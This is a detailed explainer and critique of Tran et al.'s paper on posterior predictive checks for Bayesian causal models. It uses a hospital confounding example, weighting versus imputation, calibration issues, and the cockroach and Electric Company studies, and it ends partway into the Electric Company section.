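# "Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference" by Dustin Tran, Francisco Ruiz, Susan Athey and David Blei

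## What problem does the paper address?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, such as giving patients a drug or showing schoolchildren a television programme. The estimates depend on assumptions as well as data, because nobody can observe how the same people would have fared without the intervention. *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (Tran et al., 2016) proposes testing some of these assumptions by checking two components of a causal model separately against data. The assignment model describes who receives the treatment, and the outcome model describes what the treatment does.

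"Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference" addresses how to check whether a Bayesian causal model fits the data. Bayesian methods give every unknown quantity a probability distribution, called a prior before the data come in and a posterior afterwards. They let researchers fit elaborate causal models, with large numbers of predictors or with effects that differ from group to group, but Dustin Tran and his colleagues saw few tools for checking such models. Econometrics textbooks covered diagnostics for ordinary regressions, and analysts who matched treated to untreated people had their own routine checks, but neither dealt with Bayesian causal models.

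### A drug for the sicker patients

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a new drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Went without | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 62 (62%) |

In each of the first two rows, the recovery rate is 20 percentage points higher among patients who took the drug. Yet the drug looks harmful in the bottom row, where 58% of all patients who took it recovered, against 62% of those who did not. Severely ill patients are more likely to get the drug and less likely to recover, so the overall comparison mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of severe illness. Statisticians call this confounding. Li, Ding and Mealli (2022) use the same kind of case in their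 review of the field, *Bayesian Causal Inference*, to show how a beneficial treatment can appear harmful.

The framework that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed in 1974 gives a precise definition of the effect of a drug. Each patient has two potential outcomes, y(1) with the drug and y(0) without it. The effect on that patient is y(1) − y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over all patients. No patient both takes the drug and goes without it, so we observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

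Reading the causal effect off the separate rows therefore takes an assumption, unconfoundedness. Given the covariates (the recorded characteristics of each patient, here just severity), treatment assignment is independent of the potential outcomes:

$$(Y(0), Y(1)) \perp A \mid X$$

So the 20 severe patients who went without the drug are a fair guide to how the other 80 would have done without it. If the same holds for the mild cases, the average treatment effect is a gain of 20 points. A randomized experiment ensures unconfoundedness by design. According to Li and colleagues, it holds "at best approximately" in an observational study, where the researcher does not control who gets which treatment.

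The propensity score is the probability that a patient receives the treatment, given the covariates. Here it is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. It has to lie strictly between 0 and 1, because if every severe patient had taken the drug, the table would contain no untreated severe patients to compare them with.

### One model, two halves

Tran and colleagues write all of this as a single probability model. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the outcome model and φ for those of the assignment model. In the hospital, θ would hold the four recovery rates and φ the two propensity scores. The joint distribution of everything, seen and unseen, is a product:

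$$p(\theta,\phi,\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}(0),\mathbf{y}(1),\mathbf{a}) = p(\mathbf{x})\;\underbrace{p(\phi)\,p(\mathbf{a}\mid\phi,\mathbf{x})}_{\text{assignment}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta)\,p(\mathbf{y}(0),\mathbf{y}(1)\mid\theta,\mathbf{x})}_{\text{outcome}}$$

For simplicity, Tran et al. assume each patient either receives the treatment or does not, and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. They also give θ and φ independent priors.

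To get the posterior, one holds the observed quantities fixed and integrates over the outcomes nobody saw. With **a** for the treatments patients received, **u** for the outcomes on record and **v** for the missing ones, this gives

$$p(\theta,\phi\mid\text{data}) \;\propto\; \Big[p(\phi)\,p(\mathbf{a}\mid\phi,\mathbf{x})\Big]\times\Big[p(\theta)\int p(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}\mid\theta,\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{v}\Big]$$

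The first bracket contains no θ and the second contains no φ, so the posterior splits into two independent pieces. This requires both assumptions. If assignment depended on the potential outcomes even given the covariates, the assignment term would contain the missing outcomes, so it would stay inside the integral and could not be separated from θ. If the priors were dependent, learning about one set of parameters would change beliefs about the other.

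In the hospital, what the data reveal about the severe patients' propensity score comes entirely from the fact that 80 of 100 took the drug. It would be the same if none of the 80 had recovered. What the data reveal about the recovery rate of severe patients on the drug comes from the 40 recoveries among those 80, and the doctors' prescribing habits add nothing. A researcher can therefore fit each half alone, which is what suggested to Tran and colleagues that each half could have its own check. (The separation is cleaner for fitting than for checking, because their outcome check weights patients by the assignment model's probabilities.)

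Li and colleagues note that analysts adopt the independent priors mainly for convenience, and that with many covariates these priors can amount to a strong assumption. They cite work by Antonio Linero on priors that shrink the coefficients of large regressions. When combined with independence, many of these priors put nearly all their weight on there being almost no confounding bias, so firmly that no amount of data would correct it. Tran and colleagues concede that the split posterior can behave badly in repeated use, and they leave checks that involve assignments and outcomes jointly to future work.

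### Why criticism is a separate job from estimation

Fitting a model does not reveal whether the model is any good. Bayes' rule delivers a posterior for whatever model and data one supplies, and the posterior from a bad model can be narrow and confident. The statistician George Box built an account of scientific work around this point in papers of 1976 and 1980. Blei (2011), in *Posterior Predictive Checks*, a set of lecture notes, retraces the argument. For data y, unknowns θ and a model M, the joint distribution factors as

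$$p(y,\theta\mid M) = p(\theta\mid y, M)\;p(y\mid M)$$

The first factor is the posterior, which is all one needs for estimation if one believes M. The second is the distribution of data sets one would expect if M were true. Only this second factor can reveal that M is faulty, which happens when the observed data are very improbable under it.

Box concluded that estimation and criticism need different theories. He used Bayes' theorem to estimate parameters "conditional on the adequacy of the entertained model". Criticism does not assume that the model is adequate, and for this he used frequentist sampling theory, which describes how a quantity varies over repeated data sets.

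Blei (2014), in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, turned these ideas into a cycle he named Box's loop. The analyst builds a model, infers its hidden quantities from data, criticizes the fit, and then either uses the model or revises it and repeats the cycle. Blei called this "an attempt at revival" of work that Box and collaborators had done mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. They focused on the scientific method, with its cycle of designed experiments and revised models. Blei thought the loop suited recommendation systems and exploratory analysis just as well, now that computers could fit complicated models quickly. The 2016 paper supplies the criticism step for causal models. At the same time, Tran was building Edward, a software library for the whole cycle.

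### A posterior predictive check, step by step

Box's check drew the model's parameters from the prior and then simulated data from the model. In 1984 Rubin proposed drawing the parameters from the posterior instead. He reasoned that if the model is adequate, a repeat of the study should produce data that resemble the actual data in the respects that matter. His method, called a posterior predictive check, compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model.

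Tran's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Programming for Deep Learning*, introduces Box's loop with a child who flips a coin ten times and models the flips as independent, with one unknown probability of heads. Suppose the child starts with a uniform prior on that probability and gets five tails followed by five heads. Checking the model then takes four steps.

1. Choose a discrepancy, the quantity to compare. Here it is the number of times the sequence switches between heads and tails.
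2. Compute the realized discrepancy, its value on the observed data. The child's sequence has one switch.
3. Build the reference distribution. Draw a probability of heads from the posterior, simulate ten flips with it, count the switches, and repeat many times.
4. Locate the realized discrepancy in the reference distribution. Only about 4.6% of simulated sequences have one switch or none.

The fitted model seldom produces flips as clumped as these, so the child has reason to doubt that the flips were independent with a constant chance of heads.

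Checking the number of heads instead of the number of switches would have missed the problem. The observed number, five, falls at the exact centre of its reference distribution because the posterior for the probability of heads is based on those same five heads. The sequence in Tran's thesis, which has two heads and three switches, would pass both checks. About 55% of simulated sequences have three switches or fewer. Box's version of the check would also have missed the clumping in the first sequence. Under a uniform prior, many of the simulated coins are heavily biased and produce few switches, so about 23% of the simulated sequences have one switch or none.

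In 1996 Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern popularized discrepancies that depend on the model's hidden quantities as well as on the data. The realized discrepancy then varies across posterior draws, so it has a distribution rather than a single value. Such discrepancies matter for causal models because the hidden quantities include half of all the potential outcomes. Unlike the child, who saw all ten flips, the hospital observes only one outcome for each patient.

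Statisticians have objected that these checks use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to judge it, and that the tail probabilities are not calibrated, so 4.6% is not the rate of false alarms. In his lecture notes, Blei answers that one can hold some data out of the fitting, and that a plot is a better guide than a single number. To the complaint that such a check cannot settle a hard decision like approving a drug, he replies that it should not be used for one. Tran also advises against treating a single check as decisive and values the checks for showing where a model needs revision.

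### Two assumptions that data cannot test

Tran and colleagues say explicitly that their method assumes unconfoundedness, because the data cannot test it. In the hospital's table, 40 of the 80 severe patients on the drug recovered. Under unconfoundedness, 24 of them (30%) would have recovered without it, the same rate as among the severe patients who did not get the drug. But suppose the doctors had chosen the more robust of the severe patients, using signs that never reached the records, and 40 of the 80 would have recovered anyway. Then the drug made no difference to the recovery rate in that group, but the table would be the same. Testing the assumption would require the untreated outcomes of treated patients, which do not exist.

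Researchers can gather indirect evidence for unconfoundedness by looking for an "effect" where none should exist, such as on something they measured before treatment began, or by seeing whether the estimate stays about the same when they change the covariates. Tran and colleagues think these exercises can make unconfoundedness more plausible but don't test it. They recommend doing them first, then checking the remaining assumptions.

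The correlation between a patient's two potential outcomes is also untestable. Among the severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Perhaps everyone who would recover without the drug would also recover with it, so the drug saves 20% of the severe patients and hurts nobody. Or perhaps the two groups don't overlap, so the drug saves 50% and prevents the recovery of 30%. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases, because they show only one outcome for each patient.

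A mistake about the correlation usually matters less than a mistake about unconfoundedness. The average effect is 20 points in either case, and Li and colleagues confirm that the average effect in a population does not depend on the correlation. The share of patients who benefit does depend on it, and so do inferences about the average effect among the people in the study. More data will not help with those quantities, because the posterior for the correlation is generally the same as the prior. Li and colleagues suggest varying the correlation from 0 to 1 and seeing how much the answer changes.

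## How are the two parts of a causal model checked?

The assignment check is an ordinary posterior predictive check, because the records include every patient's treatment. The outcome check is harder because its discrepancy involves both potential outcomes of every patient. The records include only one outcome per patient, so the analyst has to estimate the realized discrepancy.

### Checking who got the treatment

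Tran and colleagues set out the assignment check as Algorithm 1. The analyst chooses a discrepancy T(**a**, φ), a function of the treatments and the assignment parameters, and repeats four steps many times:

1. Draw assignment parameters φ from their posterior.
2. Simulate a treatment for every patient, using those parameters and the patient's real covariates.
3. Compute the discrepancy on the simulated treatments. This adds one value to the reference distribution.
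4. Compute the discrepancy on the real treatments with the same φ. This adds one value to the realized discrepancy.

The discrepancy they use in their own studies is the average log-likelihood of the assignments:

$$T(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_i(a_i)$$

Here π<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the treatment that patient i received, averaged over the posterior for φ. Averaging removes the dependence on φ, so the realized discrepancy is a single number.

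Suppose the model fitted to the hospital's data gives severe patients a 0.8 chance of the drug and mild patients a 0.2 chance. Of the 200 patients, 160 received the likelier treatment for their group and 40 the less likely one, so T = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, which is also the centre of the reference distribution. An overconfident model, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would do badly because we would expect T to be near −0.33, give or take 0.05, but its value for the real assignments would be −0.54.

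However, this discrepancy can fail to detect that a covariate is missing. Suppose the assignment model leaves out severity and gives everyone a 0.5 chance of the drug. Then every patient contributes log 0.5 whatever treatment they received, and T is −0.69 for the real assignments and for every simulated set. The model passes, although it omits the one covariate that causes the confounding. An analyst worried about a particular covariate needs a discrepancy that involves it, such as the number of severe patients who took the drug. That count would expose the error here, since the model predicts about 50 and the true number is 80. Tran and colleagues call this kind of discrepancy "targeted" and an overall summary "omnibus".

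### A discrepancy built from treatment effects

For the outcome model, one candidate is the average log-likelihood of both potential outcomes. Tran and colleagues use a different one in their studies, an adjusted squared error of the treatment effect. Write d<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub>(1) − y<sub>i</sub>(0) for the effect on patient i, and t<sub>i</sub> for the effect that the model predicts given θ and the patient's covariates. The discrepancy is

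$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(d_i-t_i)^2-d_i^2\Big]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[t_i^2-2t_id_i\Big]$$

The adjustment comes from *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015). Athey and Imbens wanted to divide a population into groups with different treatment effects. They used squared error to compare possible divisions, and subtracted the squared effect because it is the same for every division and so cannot change the ranking.

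The subtraction also helps in a model check because it removes the term d<sub>i</sub>². That term contains the product y<sub>i</sub>(1)y<sub>i</sub>(0), and no data set shows both outcomes for the same patient. Without it, the discrepancy is linear in the outcomes, so an analyst can estimate the part with y(1) from treated patients and the part with y(0) from untreated ones. Tran and colleagues write that their weighting method also covers polynomials of such terms. As stated, that claim is too broad, because the method cannot estimate a product of one patient's two outcomes.

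Dropping d<sub>i</sub>² also limits what the check can detect. If the model predicts the same effect t for everyone, the discrepancy reduces to t² − 2t times the average effect. The spread of the outcomes then affects the check only through the width of the reference distribution. If the model fixes the effect at zero, the discrepancy is zero for any data, so the model cannot fail the check.

### Weighting the outcomes on record

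Algorithm 2 is the outcome check. Each repetition again has four steps:

1. Draw outcome parameters θ from their posterior.
2. Simulate both potential outcomes for every patient.
3. Compute the discrepancy on the simulated outcomes, which gives one value of the reference distribution.
4. Estimate the discrepancy on the real data with the same θ, using only the outcomes on record.

The fourth step relies on inverse probability weighting, which divides each observed value by the probability of the treatment the patient received. If the discrepancy is a sum of terms f¹ that involve y(1) and terms f⁰ that involve y(0), the estimate is

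$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i=1]}{\pi_i(1)}\,f^1(y_i(1),\theta)+\frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i=0]}{\pi_i(0)}\,f^0(y_i(0),\theta)\right]$$

The indicator 𝟙[a<sub>i</sub> = 1] equals one for treated patients and zero for the rest. (As printed in the paper, the formula appears to have the two indicators swapped, which would call for exactly the outcomes nobody observed. The paper's own derivation of the treated term pairs them correctly.)

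In the hospital, each of the 80 severe patients on the drug counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, so together they represent all 100 severe patients. Each of the 20 mild patients on the drug counts as five. The weighted number of recoveries on the drug is 40 × 1.25 + 18 × 5 = 140 out of 200, or 70%. Without the drug, it is 100 out of 200, or 50%. The difference is the 20-point effect that the overall comparison did not show. If the outcome model also predicts an effect of 0.2 for everyone, the realized discrepancy is 0.2² − 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, at the centre of its reference distribution.

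### Why not fill in the missing outcomes?

The obvious alternative is imputation, in which the analyst draws each missing outcome from the fitted model and computes the discrepancy on the completed data. Tran and colleagues object that the imputed values agree with the model by construction, so only the observed half of the data can reveal a poor fit. They add that the check depends on the treatments people happened to receive and may not generalize to others.

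The first objection has an exact form. Take one patient who receives the treatment with probability p. Let m* be the true mean of the quantity we want, say y(1), and m the mean according to the model. With probability p we observe the outcome, which averages m*. Otherwise we impute it, and the imputed value averages m. The bias is therefore

$$\big[p\,m^*+(1-p)\,m\big]-m^*=(p-1)(m^*-m)$$

The bias disappears if the model's mean is correct or if everyone is treated. But a check that is unbiased only when the model is correct is of limited use for testing the model.

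Suppose p = 0.4, m* = 10 and m = 7. Imputation gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 on average, a bias of −1.8. Weighting counts the outcome as y/0.4 when we observe it and as zero otherwise, so the weighted outcome averages 0.4 × 10/0.4 = 10. The model is off by 3, but compared with the imputed average it seems to be off by only 8.2 − 7 = 1.2.

The advantage of weighting depends on the assignment model. If that model wrongly puts the probability at 0.5, weighting gives 0.4 × 10/0.5 = 8, which is further from the truth than imputation. An outcome model that correctly predicts a mean of 10 would then be compared with a realized value of 8 and could be wrongly rejected. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a bad assignment model can make the outcome test fail, so it makes sense to check the assignment model first.

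They describe their strategy as based on propensity scores and on doubly robust estimation, a family of methods that stay correct if either the assignment model or the outcome model is correct. Their formula is plain weighting, though, and lacks that protection. A doubly robust estimate would start from the outcome model's prediction and weight only the error:

$$m+\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=1]}{\hat p}\,(y-m)$$

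Here p̂ is the assignment model's probability. With m = 7 and the wrong p̂ of 0.5, the formula averages 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 9.4. With the right p̂ it averages 10, and with m = 10 it averages 10 for any p̂. A version of Algorithm 2 built on this formula would not make a correct outcome model look wrong because the assignment model is faulty.

Imputation is easier to justify in the setting for which its advocates proposed it. In *Multiple Imputation for Model Checking*, Gelman, Van Mechelen and colleagues (2005) wanted graphs that a scientist could read without allowing for gaps in the data. One of their examples is an experiment on skull growth in 50 rats, of which only 22 survived all seven measurements. A plot of the survivors mixes the effects of growth and survival. They imputed the missing measurements, plotted the spread of skull heights at each age, and compared it with 20 data sets simulated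 from the model. In the high-dose group, the spread looked somewhat smaller than the model assumed. The evidence was only suggestive, but it led them to try a model with a separate variance for each group.

Their approach also avoids modelling why data are missing, provided the missingness depends only on what was observed. This was useful for the rat data, where 252 of the 350 planned measurements were recorded. But in a causal study, the model being tested would have to fill in half of the potential outcomes.

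### How a correct model can fail

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, which creates a weakness in Algorithm 2 that Tran and colleagues do not discuss. The algorithm weights the observed outcomes but not the simulated ones. It computes the reference distribution from complete sets of potential outcomes but estimates the realized discrepancy from half of them, so the two have different spreads even if the model is perfect.

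The difference can be large. Suppose y(1) and y(0) are independent and normal, with means 5 and 4 and variance 1 each, and a coin flip decides the treatment. The effect d = y(1) − y(0) has mean 1 and variance 2. Its weighted estimate for one patient is 2y(1) if the patient is treated and −2y(0) if not. This estimate also has mean 1, but its mean square is ½ × 4 × 26 + ½ × 4 × 17 = 86, so its variance is 85.

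Even if the analyst knows the parameters exactly, so that the model is correct in every respect, the spread of the realized discrepancy is about 6.5 times that of the reference distribution, and the discrepancy falls outside the central 95% of that distribution about three quarters of the time. A larger sample does not help, because both spreads shrink at the same rate.

Most of this noise comes from the level of the outcomes. Subtracting 4.5 from every outcome leaves all treatment effects unchanged but reduces the variance of the weighted estimate from 85 to 4. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on where zero falls on the outcome scale.

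The remedy is to treat the simulated data like the real data. For each simulated data set, the analyst also simulates the treatments, hides the outcomes that those treatments would leave unobserved, and weights the rest. Gelman and colleagues give the general principle that replications must reproduce the pattern of missing data if the test quantity depends on it. In the example, both variances would then be 85. A correct model would no longer fail so often, but the check would not be very sensitive, because in a study of 200 patients the estimated average effect of 1 would have a standard error of 0.65.

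Keeping the real treatments fixed in the simulations makes the check more sensitive. The observed and simulated data then share the noise from treatment assignment, and the remaining variance in the example is about 4. Errors in the assignment probabilities also matter less, because they distort both datasets in the same way. If the outcome model correctly predicts a mean of 10 but the weights use an assignment probability of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.4, the real and simulated data both give about 8. The drawback is that the check again depends on the treatments people actually received, which was one of the objections to imputation.

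Applying the same formula to the data and to copies drawn from the posterior predictive distribution also brings the check closer to a known guarantee. The guarantee covers any statistic that the analyst fixes in advance and computes the same way on both. If the data come from the model, prior included, the p-value is at most α with probability at most 2α, so a correct model would fail a test at the 5% level at most 10% of the time. Xiao-Li Meng proved this in 1994 for an unlimited number of copies, and *Monte Carlo testing* (Barber and Ramdas, 2026) extends it to any finite number. Algorithm 2 as written is not covered, because it applies one formula to the data and another to the copies.

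### Using the data twice

In both checks above, the hospital's realized discrepancy fell at the exact centre of the reference distribution, as the child's count of heads did, because the model's probabilities came from the same data used to check them. Reusing the data lets bad models pass, which is the opposite of the danger in the last example.

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an extreme case in which an analyst fits a normal distribution with known variance to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The check uses the sample average as its discrepancy. The fitted model centres its simulations on the observed average, so with enough data the p-value approaches 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. Earlier statisticians had proposed rescaling such p-values so that they spread evenly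 between 0 and 1 under a correct model. Moran and colleagues show that in this example the rescaled p-values spread just as evenly when the model is wrong, because rescaling cannot restore information that the original p-values lacked.

Tran and colleagues knew of the problem. In a footnote to the assignment check, they propose computing the realized discrepancy on held-out assignments, meaning treatments not used to fit the model, and they report doing this in their own study. They don't describe doing the same for the outcomes.

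Blei later worked out the general method with Moran and Ranganath. The analyst splits the data, fits the model to one part, and checks whether the other part looks like a draw from the fitted model. One of their discrepancies, the negative log-likelihood, generalizes the 2016 paper's assignment log-likelihood and reverses its sign. They prove that if the model is correct and the discrepancy becomes normally distributed in large samples, the p-values are uniform in the limit. In one experiment, they fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations. The held-out check rejected the model when the prior was too loose to prevent overfitting, while the ordinary check gave p-values near 0.5 for every prior tested.

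Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, showed by simulation that the version of the method in Moran and colleagues' first preprint was not calibrated. Moran and colleagues then proved this and revised the method, and the two teams arrived at the same check.

Splitting the data leaves less for both fitting and checking, and the result depends on the split. Li and Huggins also found that a single split can miss an error, however much data there is, if the model correctly predicts the average of the discrepancy. For example, suppose a normal model assumes too large a variance and the discrepancy is the sample mean. If the assumed variance is large enough, the check will almost never reject the model. Their alternative combines checks from several splits and will almost certainly detect such errors given enough data, though a single split does better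 in small samples or when the error is large.

For Algorithm 2, holding out patients would deal with the double use of data but not with the mismatch in weighting, because the variances would still be 2 and 85 in the held-out group. An analyst can test for both faults by simulating many data sets from a known model, analysing each one, and checking whether the resulting probabilities are uniform. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) describe this method in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* as a way to verify that software computes posteriors correctly. Applied to a causal check, it would produce p-values bunched near 0.5 if the double use of data dominated, and near 0 and 1 if the weighting mismatch did. The analyst has to refit the model to every simulated data set, which can be slow for the elaborate models that most need checking.

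## What did the tests on simulated and real data show?

Tran and colleagues tried their checks on one simulated data set, where they knew the right answers, and on two real studies taken from a textbook. On the simulated data, the checks gave the right result for every model. In the real studies, they rejected simple models and passed more flexible ones. The paper gives no estimates of the treatment effects, so readers cannot tell whether the rejected models estimated them incorrectly.

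### A simulation with known answers

The simulated data describe 10,000 people, each with ten covariates spread evenly between 0 and 1. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no variables, turns the covariates into each person's probability of treatment. The outcome is a weighted sum of the covariates plus a constant treatment effect and normally distributed noise. Tran and colleagues fitted their models using 1,000 posterior samples from the program Stan.

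"Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference" compared a correct model with two faulty ones. The "wrong outcomes" model left the first covariate out of the outcome model. The "wrong assignment" model replaced each person's treatment probability p with 0.7 + 0.3p, so nobody's probability could fall below 0.7. The paper also compared two settings. In the "science-fiction" setting, the analyst sees both potential outcomes for everyone, so the outcome check needs no weights. In the "fiction" setting, the analyst sees only one outcome per person, and there are no hidden confounders.

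| Model | Assignment check | Outcome check, both outcomes visible | Outcome check, one outcome visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong outcomes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Wrong assignment | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The outcome check detected the missing covariate even with half the potential outcomes hidden. When the treatment effect is the same for everyone, the check amounts to comparing the outcome model's estimate of the effect with the weighted difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people. Omitting a covariate that influences both treatment and outcome biases the outcome model's estimate. The assignment model still includes that covariate, so the weights correct for it and the two estimates differ. If the covariate had influenced the outcome but not the treatment, the outcome model's estimate would have been about right, and the faulty model could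 well have passed the check.

The large sample also made the error easier to detect. Suppose the first covariate has a coefficient of 1 in both the assignment model and the outcome model, and the noise has variance 1. Omitting the covariate then shifts the estimated effect by roughly 0.1. With 10,000 people, the average effect in the simulated data sets has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the error is obvious. With 262 people, the number of apartments in the cockroach study below, the standard deviation is about 0.09, and the test would usually miss the error.

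Tran and colleagues repeated the outcome check on the "wrong outcomes" model with imputation instead of weighting, and the model passed. They blame the bias of imputation, but for a regression like this one the problem is worse than bias. Imputing a treated person's missing outcome from the model gives that person an effect equal to the model's effect plus the person's residual, the gap between the observed outcome and the prediction. For an untreated person, it gives the model's effect minus the residual. Least squares with an intercept makes the residuals average zero in both groups, so the average effect in the completed data equals the model's effect, whatever the true effect is. (The simulated regression has no intercept, so the match there is close but not exact.)

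If half of the 10,000 people received the treatment, the "wrong assignment" model would still predict at least 7,000 treated people, an error of more than 40 standard deviations. Surprisingly, the outcome check still passed with weights from this model. Suppose everyone's true probability of treatment is 0.5, the model puts it at 0.7, and the average outcomes are 5 with the treatment and 4 without. The weighted averages would be 5 × 0.5/0.7 = 3.6 and 4 × 0.5/0.3 = 6.7, which makes an effect of +1 look like −3.1. Tran and colleagues warn of this danger but don't explain why the bad weights did no harm here.

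They show the results as plots for this one data set. Estimating how often a correct model would fail, or a wrong one pass, would take many simulated data sets, with smaller faults and smaller samples. These error rates matter because the outcome check weights the real data but not the simulated data, which can make correct models fail. One pass by one correct model is little evidence of how often that happens.

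### Cockroaches in city apartments

The first study on real data examines whether a pest management programme reduced the number of cockroaches in urban apartments. The data come from a textbook by Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill. Stan's documentation quotes their description, which lists 160 treated apartments and 104 controls, but the public version of the data has 262 apartments in total. It records the number of cockroaches trapped in each apartment before and after treatment, the number of trap-days (traps multiplied by days), and whether the building was reserved for elderly residents.

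The data appear to come from a study of New York public housing by Kass, McKelvey and colleagues (2009), *Effectiveness of an Integrated Pest Management Intervention*. That study also had 262 apartments at its three-month follow-up and used the same covariates. If it is the source, the 2016 paper misdescribes the treatment as applying "the pesticide". The treated apartments got cleaning, crack sealing and baits, while the control apartments were still offered routine insecticide spraying. The effect would then be the difference between two methods of pest control.

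Tran and colleagues modelled treatment with a logistic regression on the earlier cockroach count and the type of building. The assignment check raised no concern, but a logistic regression can hardly fail this check. Write η<sub>i</sub> for the log-odds of treatment in apartment i, which is a weighted sum of the covariates x<sub>i</sub>, and p̂<sub>i</sub> for the fitted probability. Fitting by maximum likelihood forces the covariates of the treated apartments to add up to what the model predicts, and the log-likelihood depends on the treatments only through those sums:

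$$\sum_i a_i x_i=\sum_i \hat p_i x_i \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \sum_i\big[a_i\eta_i-\log(1+e^{\eta_i})\big]=\sum_i\big[\hat p_i\eta_i-\log(1+e^{\eta_i})\big]$$

The left side of the second equation, the realized log-likelihood, equals the right side, its average over simulated treatments, even if the true relationship is not logistic. A prior makes the two sides slightly unequal. Tran and colleagues used held-out assignments, but the equality also holds on average in new data from the same population, apart from estimation error. The faulty assignment model in the simulation could fail because its floor of 0.7 meant that it was not a logistic regression.

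Kass and colleagues' account suggests a serious fault that this check would miss. They assigned whole buildings, eight to the new programme and five to usual care, and did not randomize. The logistic model treats each apartment as a separate decision, so data simulated from it would have both treated and untreated apartments in nearly every building. The number of mixed buildings would be a good targeted discrepancy, since the real number was zero, but nobody can compute it from the public data, which have no building labels.

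For the outcomes, Tran and colleagues began with a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. With e<sub>i</sub> for trap-days, s<sub>i</sub> for a building reserved for the elderly, r<sub>i</sub> for the earlier count and a<sub>i</sub> for treatment, the expected count is

$$\mu_i=e_i\exp(\theta_0+\theta_1s_i+\theta_2r_i+\theta_3a_i)$$

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. This model failed the outcome check, and Tran and colleagues attributed the failure to overdispersion, meaning that real counts vary far more than that. They tried two revisions with the same expected count:

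- A negative binomial model has variance μ + μ²/θ<sub>4</sub>, which grows with the square of the mean.
- A normal model has variance θ<sub>4</sub>μ, which grows in proportion to the mean.

In each case the data determine θ<sub>4</sub>. They judged the normal model the most plausible of the three.

### Was the effect wrong, or only the uncertainty?

A Poisson model can fail this check because its treatment effect is wrong or because its reference distribution is too narrow. In the lecture slides *Generalized Linear Models*, Junker (2016) fits the same data by classical methods, first with a Poisson model and then with a model whose variance is proportional to the mean. In the second model, the estimated variance is about 65 times the mean. The percentages below follow from Junker's coefficients and standard errors.

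| | Poisson | Variance proportional to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment coefficient | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Estimated reduction in cockroaches | 40% | 40% |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 37% to 43% | 12% to 60% |

The estimated effect is the same, and only the uncertainty changes. The average count was about 26, so under the Poisson model the variances of an apartment's two potential outcomes add up to roughly 51. The average effect over 262 apartments then has a standard deviation of √(51/262), or about 0.44 cockroaches. Multiplying the variance by 65 raises the standard deviation to about 3.6. A Poisson model with the right average effect would still be likely to fail the check, because chance alone moves the real average by several cockroaches.

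So the model almost certainly failed because its reference distribution was too narrow. That is still a fault, since a housing authority that believed the Poisson interval would be far too sure of the size of the benefit. Vehtari (2017), in *Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison*, found much the same with Poisson, negative binomial and zero-inflated models (the last adds a separate component for extra zeros). All of them showed a benefit, but the Poisson model was "overconfident".

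Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because none of the three models in the 2016 paper allows for apartments in the same building having similar counts. Kass and colleagues did allow for this, and estimated that treated apartments had 0.57 times as many cockroaches as controls, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 1.00.

The preferred normal model also shows that a model can pass while simulating unrealistic counts. If the variance is 65 times the mean, an apartment with an expected count of 26 would have a standard deviation of about 41, and about a quarter of its simulated counts would be negative. The model would almost never simulate a count of exactly zero, although 94 of the 262 apartments had a count of zero. It still passed because the discrepancy concerns the average treatment effect, and passing that check requires only a reasonable mean and enough spread.

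The models would rank differently under another discrepancy, such as the share of zeros, which the page on Stan uses. Data sets simulated from the Poisson model have under 1% zeros, compared with more than 30% in the real data. For the negative binomial, the real share falls near the centre of the reference distribution. The normal model would fail this check badly. Yet fitting the zeros better need not change the estimated treatment effect much. Vehtari found that the zero-inflated model predicted better than the negative binomial but gave a similar effect.

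Extra spread also makes a wrong effect harder to detect. With a standard deviation of 3.6 cockroaches, the model's average effect could be off by five and still fall inside the central 95% of the reference distribution.

### A television programme in four grades

The second real study is a randomized experiment on *The Electric Company*, an educational television programme for children. According to R Documentation's description of the data, *The Electric Company*, researchers in Fresno and Youngstown randomized classes in four grades to watch the programme or not, and tested reading at the beginning and end of the school year. The data are average scores for 192 classes. The testing organization ETS published Ball and Bogatz's evaluation of the programme, *Reading With Television*, in 1973. Donald Rubin, whose potential outcomes framework the 2016 paper uses, co-authored the 1974 follow-up.

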